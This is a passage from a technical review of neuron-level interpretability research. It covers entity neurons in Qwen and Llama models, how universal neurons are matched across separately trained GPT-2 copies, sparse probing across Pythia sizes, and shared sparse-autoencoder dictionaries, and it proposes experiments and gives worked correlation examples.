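Both statements can be true if "early" is used loosely. In a model with 32 layers, for example, 110 of the top 200 neurons might lie in the first ten layers. Most would then be fairly early, but they would be much less concentrated than in Qwen2.5-7B. The sharp concentration is therefore a finding about three Qwen models, one of which is a fine-tuned copy of another.

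*Relation Before Entity* reports that information about the entity is available at the entity's own tokens from the earliest layers. This information begins to control the model's output much later, 31% to 44% of the network's depth after the relation does. In families with deeper top neurons, the search may be finding a later stage of the same process, so the greater depth doesn't necessarily mean that the information arrives later.

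### Why the families might differ

Yona and colleagues suggest that training data could be responsible. They note that Qwen performs best in English and Chinese, according to its documentation, and that the mechanism may be easier to see where a model has had plenty of relevant data. This doesn't obviously favour Qwen2.5-7B over the others, because the prompts are in English and the entities are famous. Researchers could test the idea with OLMo, whose training text is public, by counting how often each of the 200 entities appears in it and checking whether the 37 with trusted neurons are the most frequent.

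Gated neurons don't explain the difference between the models, because Llama and Mistral have them too. The models do differ in the number and width of their layers, but Yona and colleagues don't vary these features separately.

Tokenisers could affect the results because they determine the last token of each name, where the search records activations, and the first token of each answer, which is the only one the injection test scores. If one tokeniser splits "Michelle" into two tokens and another keeps it whole, the two models are tested differently.

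A single missing token can make model families appear to differ. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the entity in one question and recorded how this changed the model's internal state halfway through the network. They then added that change to the model's state on a question about another relation and tested how well this reproduced the effect of replacing the entity there directly. Compared with predicting no change, the transfer reduced the error by 45% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 49% in Llama-3.2-1B, but only 22% in Gemma-2-2B, which passed one of three statistical comparisons.

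These results, which make Gemma appear to handle entities differently, came from plain text without the special token that Gemma's tokeniser normally puts at the start. When the researchers restored the token, the transfer removed 58% to 68% of the error, and Gemma passed every comparison on three sets of entities.

This matters for the entity cells because Qwen's tokeniser adds no start token, so someone who develops a method on Qwen has no reason to think about one. The templates that Yona and colleagues list don't show whether the other models received their start tokens. Omitting the token doesn't harm every model equally, since Llama-3.2-1B did well without it. Gemma isn't one of the seven models in their study. Still, the start token is easy to check before attributing the differences between families to how they store knowledge.

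Another possibility is that other families spread each entity over more neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) attributes this to superposition, in which a model represents a very large number of concepts as combinations of neuron activations. If Llama-3.1-8B identifies Obama with 200 neurons that each contribute a little, injecting the best five will supply only a small part of the signal the later layers use.

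The larger models that Chen and colleagues tested give this some support. Without start tokens, transferring the change in the model's state removed 51% of the error in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 46% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The two families therefore did about equally well when the transfer included the whole change at the relevant tokens, whereas Qwen did far better with five neurons. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different entities and measures, but it suggests that Llama also has information about entities that works across questions. That information may be spread over more neurons or lie in neurons that the stability search doesn't select.

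The method could also be a poor fit for models other than Qwen2.5-7B, where it gave its clearest results. The nine injection scales, the choice of five neurons and the thresholds of the trust filter may all suit that model best. The filter also checks that neurons lie early in the model. If another family's top neurons lie deeper, more of them could fail for that reason alone, even if reversing them selectively harms recall.

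The position check's effect can be roughly estimated from Qwen2.5-7B, where 72% of the top neurons in layers 1 to 5 passed the filter. If early neurons in Llama-3.1-8B passed at the same rate, its 40 trusted neurons would imply about 56 early ones, and the other 144 would be too deep to qualify. Most of Llama's top neurons would then not be early by the filter's standard, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. If most of them are early, the position check can't be the main reason so few passed. It also can't explain why 35 of the 40 that passed then failed injection.

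### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would start by copying far more than five neurons and then narrow down. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, an experimenter could take the question "Who is the spouse of X?" and copy to the position of X:

1. the whole residual stream vector from the last token of "Barack Obama"
2. only the output of one MLP block at that token
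3. the activations of 500 neurons from that block, then 50, then 5, then 1

All values should be those the model normally has at the name, with no search over scales, and each model should receive its usual start token. If step 1 failed in Llama, the placeholder, the prompt or the scoring would be at fault, and the low injection rate would not be evidence about neurons. If step 1 succeeded but step 2 failed, one block would not be enough, and the experimenter would have to repeat the later steps with several blocks at once.

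If recall survived the first two steps but disappeared as the number of neurons fell, the failure might be due to how the neurons were chosen. The experimenter should therefore run step 3 twice, once with the neurons that rank highest for stability and once with neurons chosen for their effect on recall, for instance by the gradient method of Yan and colleagues. If five neurons chosen for their effect restored recall and the five most stable ones did not, Llama would have concentrated entity neurons that the search misses. If neither method restored recall with fewer than several hundred neurons, Llama's representation of Obama would be distributed.

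This experiment can't separate the effects of training data and architecture. That would require training models that differ in only one of the two, which is expensive at this scale but feasible with smaller models. It is unclear, though, whether smaller models have entity cells. All seven models in the study have roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the differences between them. For the same reason, the study can't show whether a much smaller or larger version of Qwen2.5 would have a neuron for Obama.

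## Matching neurons between separately trained models and between sizes

Yona and colleagues compared separately trained models by running the same search in each and counting the neurons that passed the same tests. The counts don't show whether the top neuron for Obama in Qwen2.5-7B responds to the same texts as his top neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. Neurons can't be matched by their position in a layer because their order is arbitrary, so the usual way to find a neuron's counterpart is to run both models on the same text and look for a neuron in the other model whose activation rises and falls with the first neuron's.

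### Correlation and the rotated baseline

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) brought this method from image models to language in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained 18 recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to translate English into one of five languages or to copy it. Each of the six tasks had three models, each trained on different sentences. They correlated each neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other models and kept its highest correlation.

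The correlation ρ between two neurons' activations is 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises. Bau and colleagues ignored the sign of ρ. This would also suit gated neurons, because the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary.

The best-matched neurons mattered more for translation than the worst-matched ones. In an English-Spanish model, setting the 50 best-matched of 500 neurons to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point scale. Doing the same to the 50 worst-matched neurons lowered it by only 2 or 3 points. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) also applied the method to recurrent language models.

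A high correlation doesn't prove that two models have the same neuron. Models trained on similar text contain much the same information, and among thousands of neurons one may correlate fairly well by combining several relevant signals. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* therefore subtracts a baseline. To compute it, the researchers replace the neurons in each layer of the second model with "rotated units", each of which is a random mixture of all the neurons in that layer. The layer still contains the same information, but its individual neurons are no longer separate. A neuron's score is then

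excess correlation = average over the other models of (highest ρ with any neuron − highest ρ with any rotated unit)

For example, suppose model A has a neuron that responds only to "Obama". A layer in model B has four neurons, each of which responds to a different name, and all four names are equally rare. One possible rotation gives these activations:

| Unit in model B | "Obama" | "Paris" | "Tokyo" | "FBI" | ρ with A's Obama neuron |
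|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | about 0 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | about 0 |
| Rotated unit 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rotated unit 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Rotated unit 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Rotated unit 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The highest correlation is 1 with a neuron and 0.5 with a rotated unit, so the excess is 0.5. In a layer with thousands of neurons, each rotated unit would contain only a very small part of the Obama neuron, and the excess would be close to 1. If model B represented Obama across all four neurons, as the rotated units do, its neurons would match A's no better than random mixtures.

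### How many neurons have a counterpart

The researchers applied this to five GPT-2 Medium models, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They chose such similar models because they expected less similar ones to have fewer neurons in common. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and compared each of the 98,304 neurons in one model with every neuron in the other four.

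Only 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The researchers call these universal neurons, though they acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. A neuron's best match was usually about as good in one copy as in another. On average, the highest of a neuron's four best correlations, one per copy, exceeded the lowest by only 0.049. The best match also tended to be at a similar depth to the neuron itself.

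Universal neurons have large weights and are inactive on most tokens but occasionally very active. The researchers consider this typical of neurons that respond to a single feature.

A neuron can score low even when the other models contain the same information. Bau and colleagues also ranked neurons by how well a weighted sum of all the neurons in another model could predict them. In one English-Spanish model, the identity of the current word accounted for at least 80% of the variation in seven of the top ten neurons. When they instead found each neuron's best single match in each of the other models and ranked neurons by the worst of these matches, eight of the top ten mainly tracked position in the sentence. They concluded that models often spread information about the current word over several neurons. If the same holds for entities, two models could both recognise Obama without having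 matching Obama neurons.

### Are any universal neurons entity neurons?

After examining many universal neurons by hand, the researchers wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them. Each test marks every token in the text as having a property or not, then measures how much of the variation in the neuron's activation the property explains. They describe these families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to |
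|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
| Position | How far into the text the token is |
| Syntax | Features such as negation, plurals and verb forms |
| Semantic | A topic or a kind of text, such as medical abstracts |

They also grouped some neurons by their effect on the output. For example, some make years more likely as the next token, and others make the whole prediction less certain.

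None of the families consists of neurons for individual people, places or works. The nearest examples are three semantic neurons that respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, respectively. Each covers many places, so the Japan neuron might respond to both Tokyo and Kyoto. A unigram neuron could respond to a token such as "Obama", but it would be a token detector.

This is weak evidence that universal entity neurons don't exist, because the tests weren't designed to find them. The labels came from the vocabulary, grammatical analysis, and broad topics and text types. A neuron for Barack Obama would fit none of these well, and the researchers say their semantic labels leave many interpretable neurons uncategorised. It would be easy to add a test that marks every mention of one person, for the most common names.

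Dalvi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a word's category from a model's activations, then counted the neurons that carried most of the classifiers' weight. Categories with many possible members, including locations, were spread over far more neurons than small sets of words such as "but" and "and". This result concerns how a model recognises that a word is a location, not how it recognises a particular location such as Paris.

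### Emergence during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through training. They used five copies of GPT-2 Small, each saved at three points, and 5 million tokens of text. They counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation with a given other copy passed a threshold, and averaged the results:

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | Universal at 0.5 | Universal at 0.6 |
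|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The three points are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. At a threshold of 0.5, there were already about five sixths as many universal neurons at the first point as at the third, so most of the growth came before the first point.

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. These neurons didn't necessarily keep responding to the same things, because a neuron counts as persistent if it passes the threshold at both points, even if its counterpart changes. The result is therefore compatible with Wilam's finding that the neurons most responsive to an element of Python kept changing.

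Nandan and colleagues also set neurons to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer, while removing the others made little difference. They say they removed all the others, which would make this a remarkable result because the others make up about 95% of the MLP neurons. But they also call the others "control" neurons, which might mean a smaller set. A comparison between equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from the same layers would be easier to interpret.

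### Why correlation misses rare names

A name that occurs once per million tokens appears about 100 times in 100 million tokens, and about five times in the 5 million that Nandan and colleagues used. The correlation in the larger sample therefore depends mostly on other tokens.

To see how much this matters, suppose two models each have a perfect Obama neuron. Both neurons have an activation of *h* at his name, and at other tokens their activations vary with a standard deviation of 1. This background variation is unrelated between the two models. If the name makes up a small fraction *p* of all tokens, the correlation is approximately

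ρ = *ph*² / (*ph*² + 1)

The term *ph*² is the variation that the name causes, which the neurons share, and the 1 is the background, which they don't.

| Frequency of the name or word | Occurrences in 100 million tokens | ρ if *h* = 10 | ρ if *h* = 100 | ρ if *h* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| One in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| One in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

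With an activation of 10, detectors for a very common word correlate at 0.50, but equally good detectors for the rare name correlate at 0.0001. Over 100 million independent tokens, unrelated neurons also have chance correlations of about 0.0001, and the largest of 98,304 such correlations would be around 0.0004. The search would therefore probably return the wrong neuron. Two rare-name detectors can correlate at 0.5 only if both are almost inactive on everything else.

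The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the text contains 100 uses of the token "Obama", of which 90 refer to Barack and 10 to Michelle. Model A has a token detector that responds to all 100, and model B has an entity detector that responds only to the 90. If both respond equally strongly each time and are otherwise silent, the correlation is approximately

ρ = shared responses / √(A's responses × B's responses)

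which gives 90 / √(100 × 90), or 0.95. If B's neuron also responds to 10 mentions of Barack that don't use his name, the result is 90 / √(100 × 100), or 0.90. Both values indicate a close match, although the two neurons detect different things. Ordinary text contains too few of the cases that separate them.

### A test built on mentions of entities

Using text that mentions many known entities would solve much of this. An experimenter could collect 100 mentions of each of 200 entities, record both models' activations at the last token of each name, and average each neuron's activations for each entity. Each neuron would then have a profile of 200 averages, one per entity, and the experimenter could correlate these profiles between the two models instead of correlating activations on general text.

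In the earlier example, Obama would now account for one in 200 mentions instead of one in a million tokens. With an activation of 10, the correlation between the two Obama neurons would rise to 0.33 even without averaging. Averaging over 100 mentions would cut the background variance to a hundredth and raise the correlation to 0.98. To avoid picking a chance match, the experimenter should find each counterpart using half the mentions and measure the correlation on the other half.

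These profiles still can't separate a token detector from an entity detector, because "Obama" would almost always mean Barack. A second correlation should use only the controlled names proposed earlier, "Barack Obama", "Michelle Obama" and "Tobias Obama". A token detector in model A hardly varies across these names, so its correlation with a name or entity detector in model B would be near zero. Two token detectors would also have a low correlation, because only their unrelated background variation would be left. The controls with Georgia could then separate a name detector from an entity detector.

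The experimenter should also try to predict each neuron in model A from all the neurons in model B, as Bau and colleagues did. If no single neuron in B matches A's Obama neuron well, but a weighted sum of B's neurons predicts it well on new text, B probably spreads the same information over several neurons. Reversing both neurons in a matched pair would show whether neurons that respond similarly also have the same effect on recall.

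### From 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Matching every pair of neurons takes a lot of computation in large models, so researchers studying size have mostly counted the neurons a model needs for a given feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most *k* neurons. They lowered *k* from 256 to 1 and recorded how much accuracy the classifier lost.

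They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right) and recall *R* (the share of real cases that it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a neuron responds to all 100 mentions of French footballers in a text, but also to 100 mentions of other footballers. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67. A neuron with high recall and low precision may represent something broader than the feature, such as footballers in general, or respond to several unrelated things.

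On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the features changed in different ways:

- Some gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models. These included facts about people and some kinds of context. Gurnee and colleagues relate this to the hypothesis that models learn features roughly in order of usefulness, with rarer ones appearing only at larger sizes.
- Others split. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, whereas a larger one can have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals in general then needs more neurons in the larger model.
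- Many changed little or irregularly. Parts of speech and compound words needed about as many neurons in small models as in large ones.

By analogy, a small model might have one neuron for American presidents where a larger one has separate neurons for Obama and Lincoln, but the experiments don't test this. Their factual features are classes of people, defined by properties such as occupation, gender and whether the person is alive. Some of the neurons found for these classes were broader than they first appeared. Neurons that responded to the names of athletes in a particular sport generally also responded to other words about that sport, and one apparent hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

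The results also suggest how a model could identify a person without an entity neuron. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model could represent living female footballers by combining a neuron for living people, one for women and one for footballers. Adding neurons for other properties would narrow the description further, perhaps to one person.

### Names as compound words

The experiments with compound words are more relevant to full names, because in both cases the model has to recognise a combination of tokens. For each of 21 compounds, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the whole compound but not to either of its words when paired with a different word. They found many that separated these cases almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, one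 neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

The model can still recognise the compound by adding several of these neurons together. Suppose three neurons respond as follows:

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "prime factors" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "blood pressure" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
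| "magnetic field" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, the summed activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed, though no neuron identified the phrase alone. Combining neurons this way suits two-token phrases because only one can end at any given token, so the model never has to represent two of them there at once.

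Models may recognize names as they do compound words, using neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found signs that models rely on such shared neurons most in the first quarter of their MLP layers, where nearly all the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B also lie. If those cells are shared in this way, the neuron for Michael Jackson could also respond to many phrases that are unrelated to him and aren't among the 200 entities.

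The signs are large input weights and strongly negative biases (constants added before the nonlinearity, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input is strong). *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports the same pattern in universal neurons. But it interprets the pattern, together with the neurons' rare, strong activations, as a sign that each neuron responds to one feature. The weights and biases alone are evidently not enough to tell which explanation is right for an entity cell.

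### One neuron matters less in a larger model

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond almost exclusively to French text in models of different sizes, and set one such neuron to zero in each model. This raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

Both models have a French neuron, but its responses are much more consistent across sizes than its effect. The same could be true of an Obama neuron. Testing a much larger version of Qwen2.5 only by ablation might miss the neuron because other neurons had taken over part of its function. Experiments across sizes therefore need to measure selectivity and effect separately.

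### Narrower detectors in larger OPT models

Voita and colleagues studied OPT models across a wider range of sizes, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The larger models have more token detectors and more "dead" neurons, which never activated on a varied text sample of over 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons are dead. Both types of neuron are concentrated in the first half of the network. The neurons that aren't dead are also active less often in larger models.

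The detectors for different tokens are spread over many layers. In the 66-billion-parameter model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers don't. Models with at least 13 billion parameters have many token detectors from the first layer, whereas in smaller models the number rises and then falls with depth. The difference between small and large models is even greater for detectors of two- and three-token phrases, which would include many names.

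Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the text. A person whose name occurs once per 100 million tokens would have about an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 million, and a neuron that responds only to that person would then look dead. Larger models could therefore have many neurons for obscure entities that a sample of this size would miss, or they could equally have many neurons that do nothing. Prompts that contain rare names would help distinguish the two.

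Other kinds of neuron become less common as models get larger. Small OPT models have neurons that switch on and off at fixed ranges of positions, and ten of these in one layer of the smallest model together cover every position. The largest models don't have this pattern and encode position less exactly.

The 350-million-parameter version is an exception to the trend. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons respond to many more tokens. Unlike the others, it applies normalisation, which rescales the vectors, after each attention and MLP block. The share of neurons that are universal also seems to depend on more than size. It is 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and about 1.3% in GPT-2 Medium, but only 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small. Details of design and training can evidently matter as much as size, so a comparison between sizes should hold them as constant as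 possible.

### Matching learned features across models

More recent research often matches the latents of sparse autoencoders, since a latent can combine information from many neurons. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single set of latents, called a dictionary, for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its residual stream into activations of the shared latents, and its own decoder, which converts them back.

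Model families split text into tokens differently, so the researchers extend each model's token sequence until all four sequences cover the same text. They then compare the models at the last token of each sequence. If one tokeniser splits "Mennea" into "Men" and "nea" and another keeps it whole, they compare the first model at "nea" with the second at "Mennea". This removes one of the main obstacles to matching entity neurons between Qwen and Llama.

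During training, the dictionary selects latents half of the time by combining scores from all four models, scaled so that no model dominates. The rest of the time, it uses scores from one randomly chosen model. The training objective also favors accurate reconstruction of one model's residual stream from another's latent activations.

When latents were later selected for each model separately, the shared latents' activations correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of latents from separately trained dictionaries that were matched afterwards. The shared dictionary also retained 96.6% of the variance that separate dictionaries explain. So models from four families share a great deal of information that one set of latents can represent. But the training rewards agreement, so this doesn't show that the four models would produce the same latents independently. Earlier studies cited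 by Ognev and colleagues found that most latents differ between separately trained dictionaries, even when the dictionaries differ only in their random starting weights.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of several models into a common space and trains one dictionary of 32,768 latents there. On matching text, any two of the four original models shared about 24 of their 32 most active latents, an overlap of about 0.6 (the number in common divided by the number that either model used). OLMo, which the researchers left out when training the dictionary, did equally well.

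One of the two example latents responds to number words and the other to nationalities. Like the region neurons in GPT-2, the nationality latent responds to a class rather than to one country. The comparisons in *SharedSAE* also combine latents of every kind, so neither set of results shows how often a latent for one person or place recurs.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests that such latents could be among the hardest to match. Its experiments compare dictionaries of different sizes, not models of different sizes. They link two latents if their directions or activations are similar enough, then count matches in two ways. Suppose a small dictionary has one Obama latent, and a larger one has two similar latents, one for his presidency and one for his family. The lenient count pairs the Obama latent with one of the two. The strict count discards all three, because it accepts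 a link only if neither latent has another possible partner.

Latents that were active more often were more likely to recur in larger dictionaries. Latents for rarely mentioned people would therefore be less likely to recur, unless the experimenter trains the dictionaries on text that mentions those people more often.

An experimenter could test this directly by running the same mentions of the 200 PopQA entities through the four models that share a dictionary, selecting latents separately for each model, and counting the entities for which the same latent responds selectively in all four. Repeating this with separately trained dictionaries would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared training.
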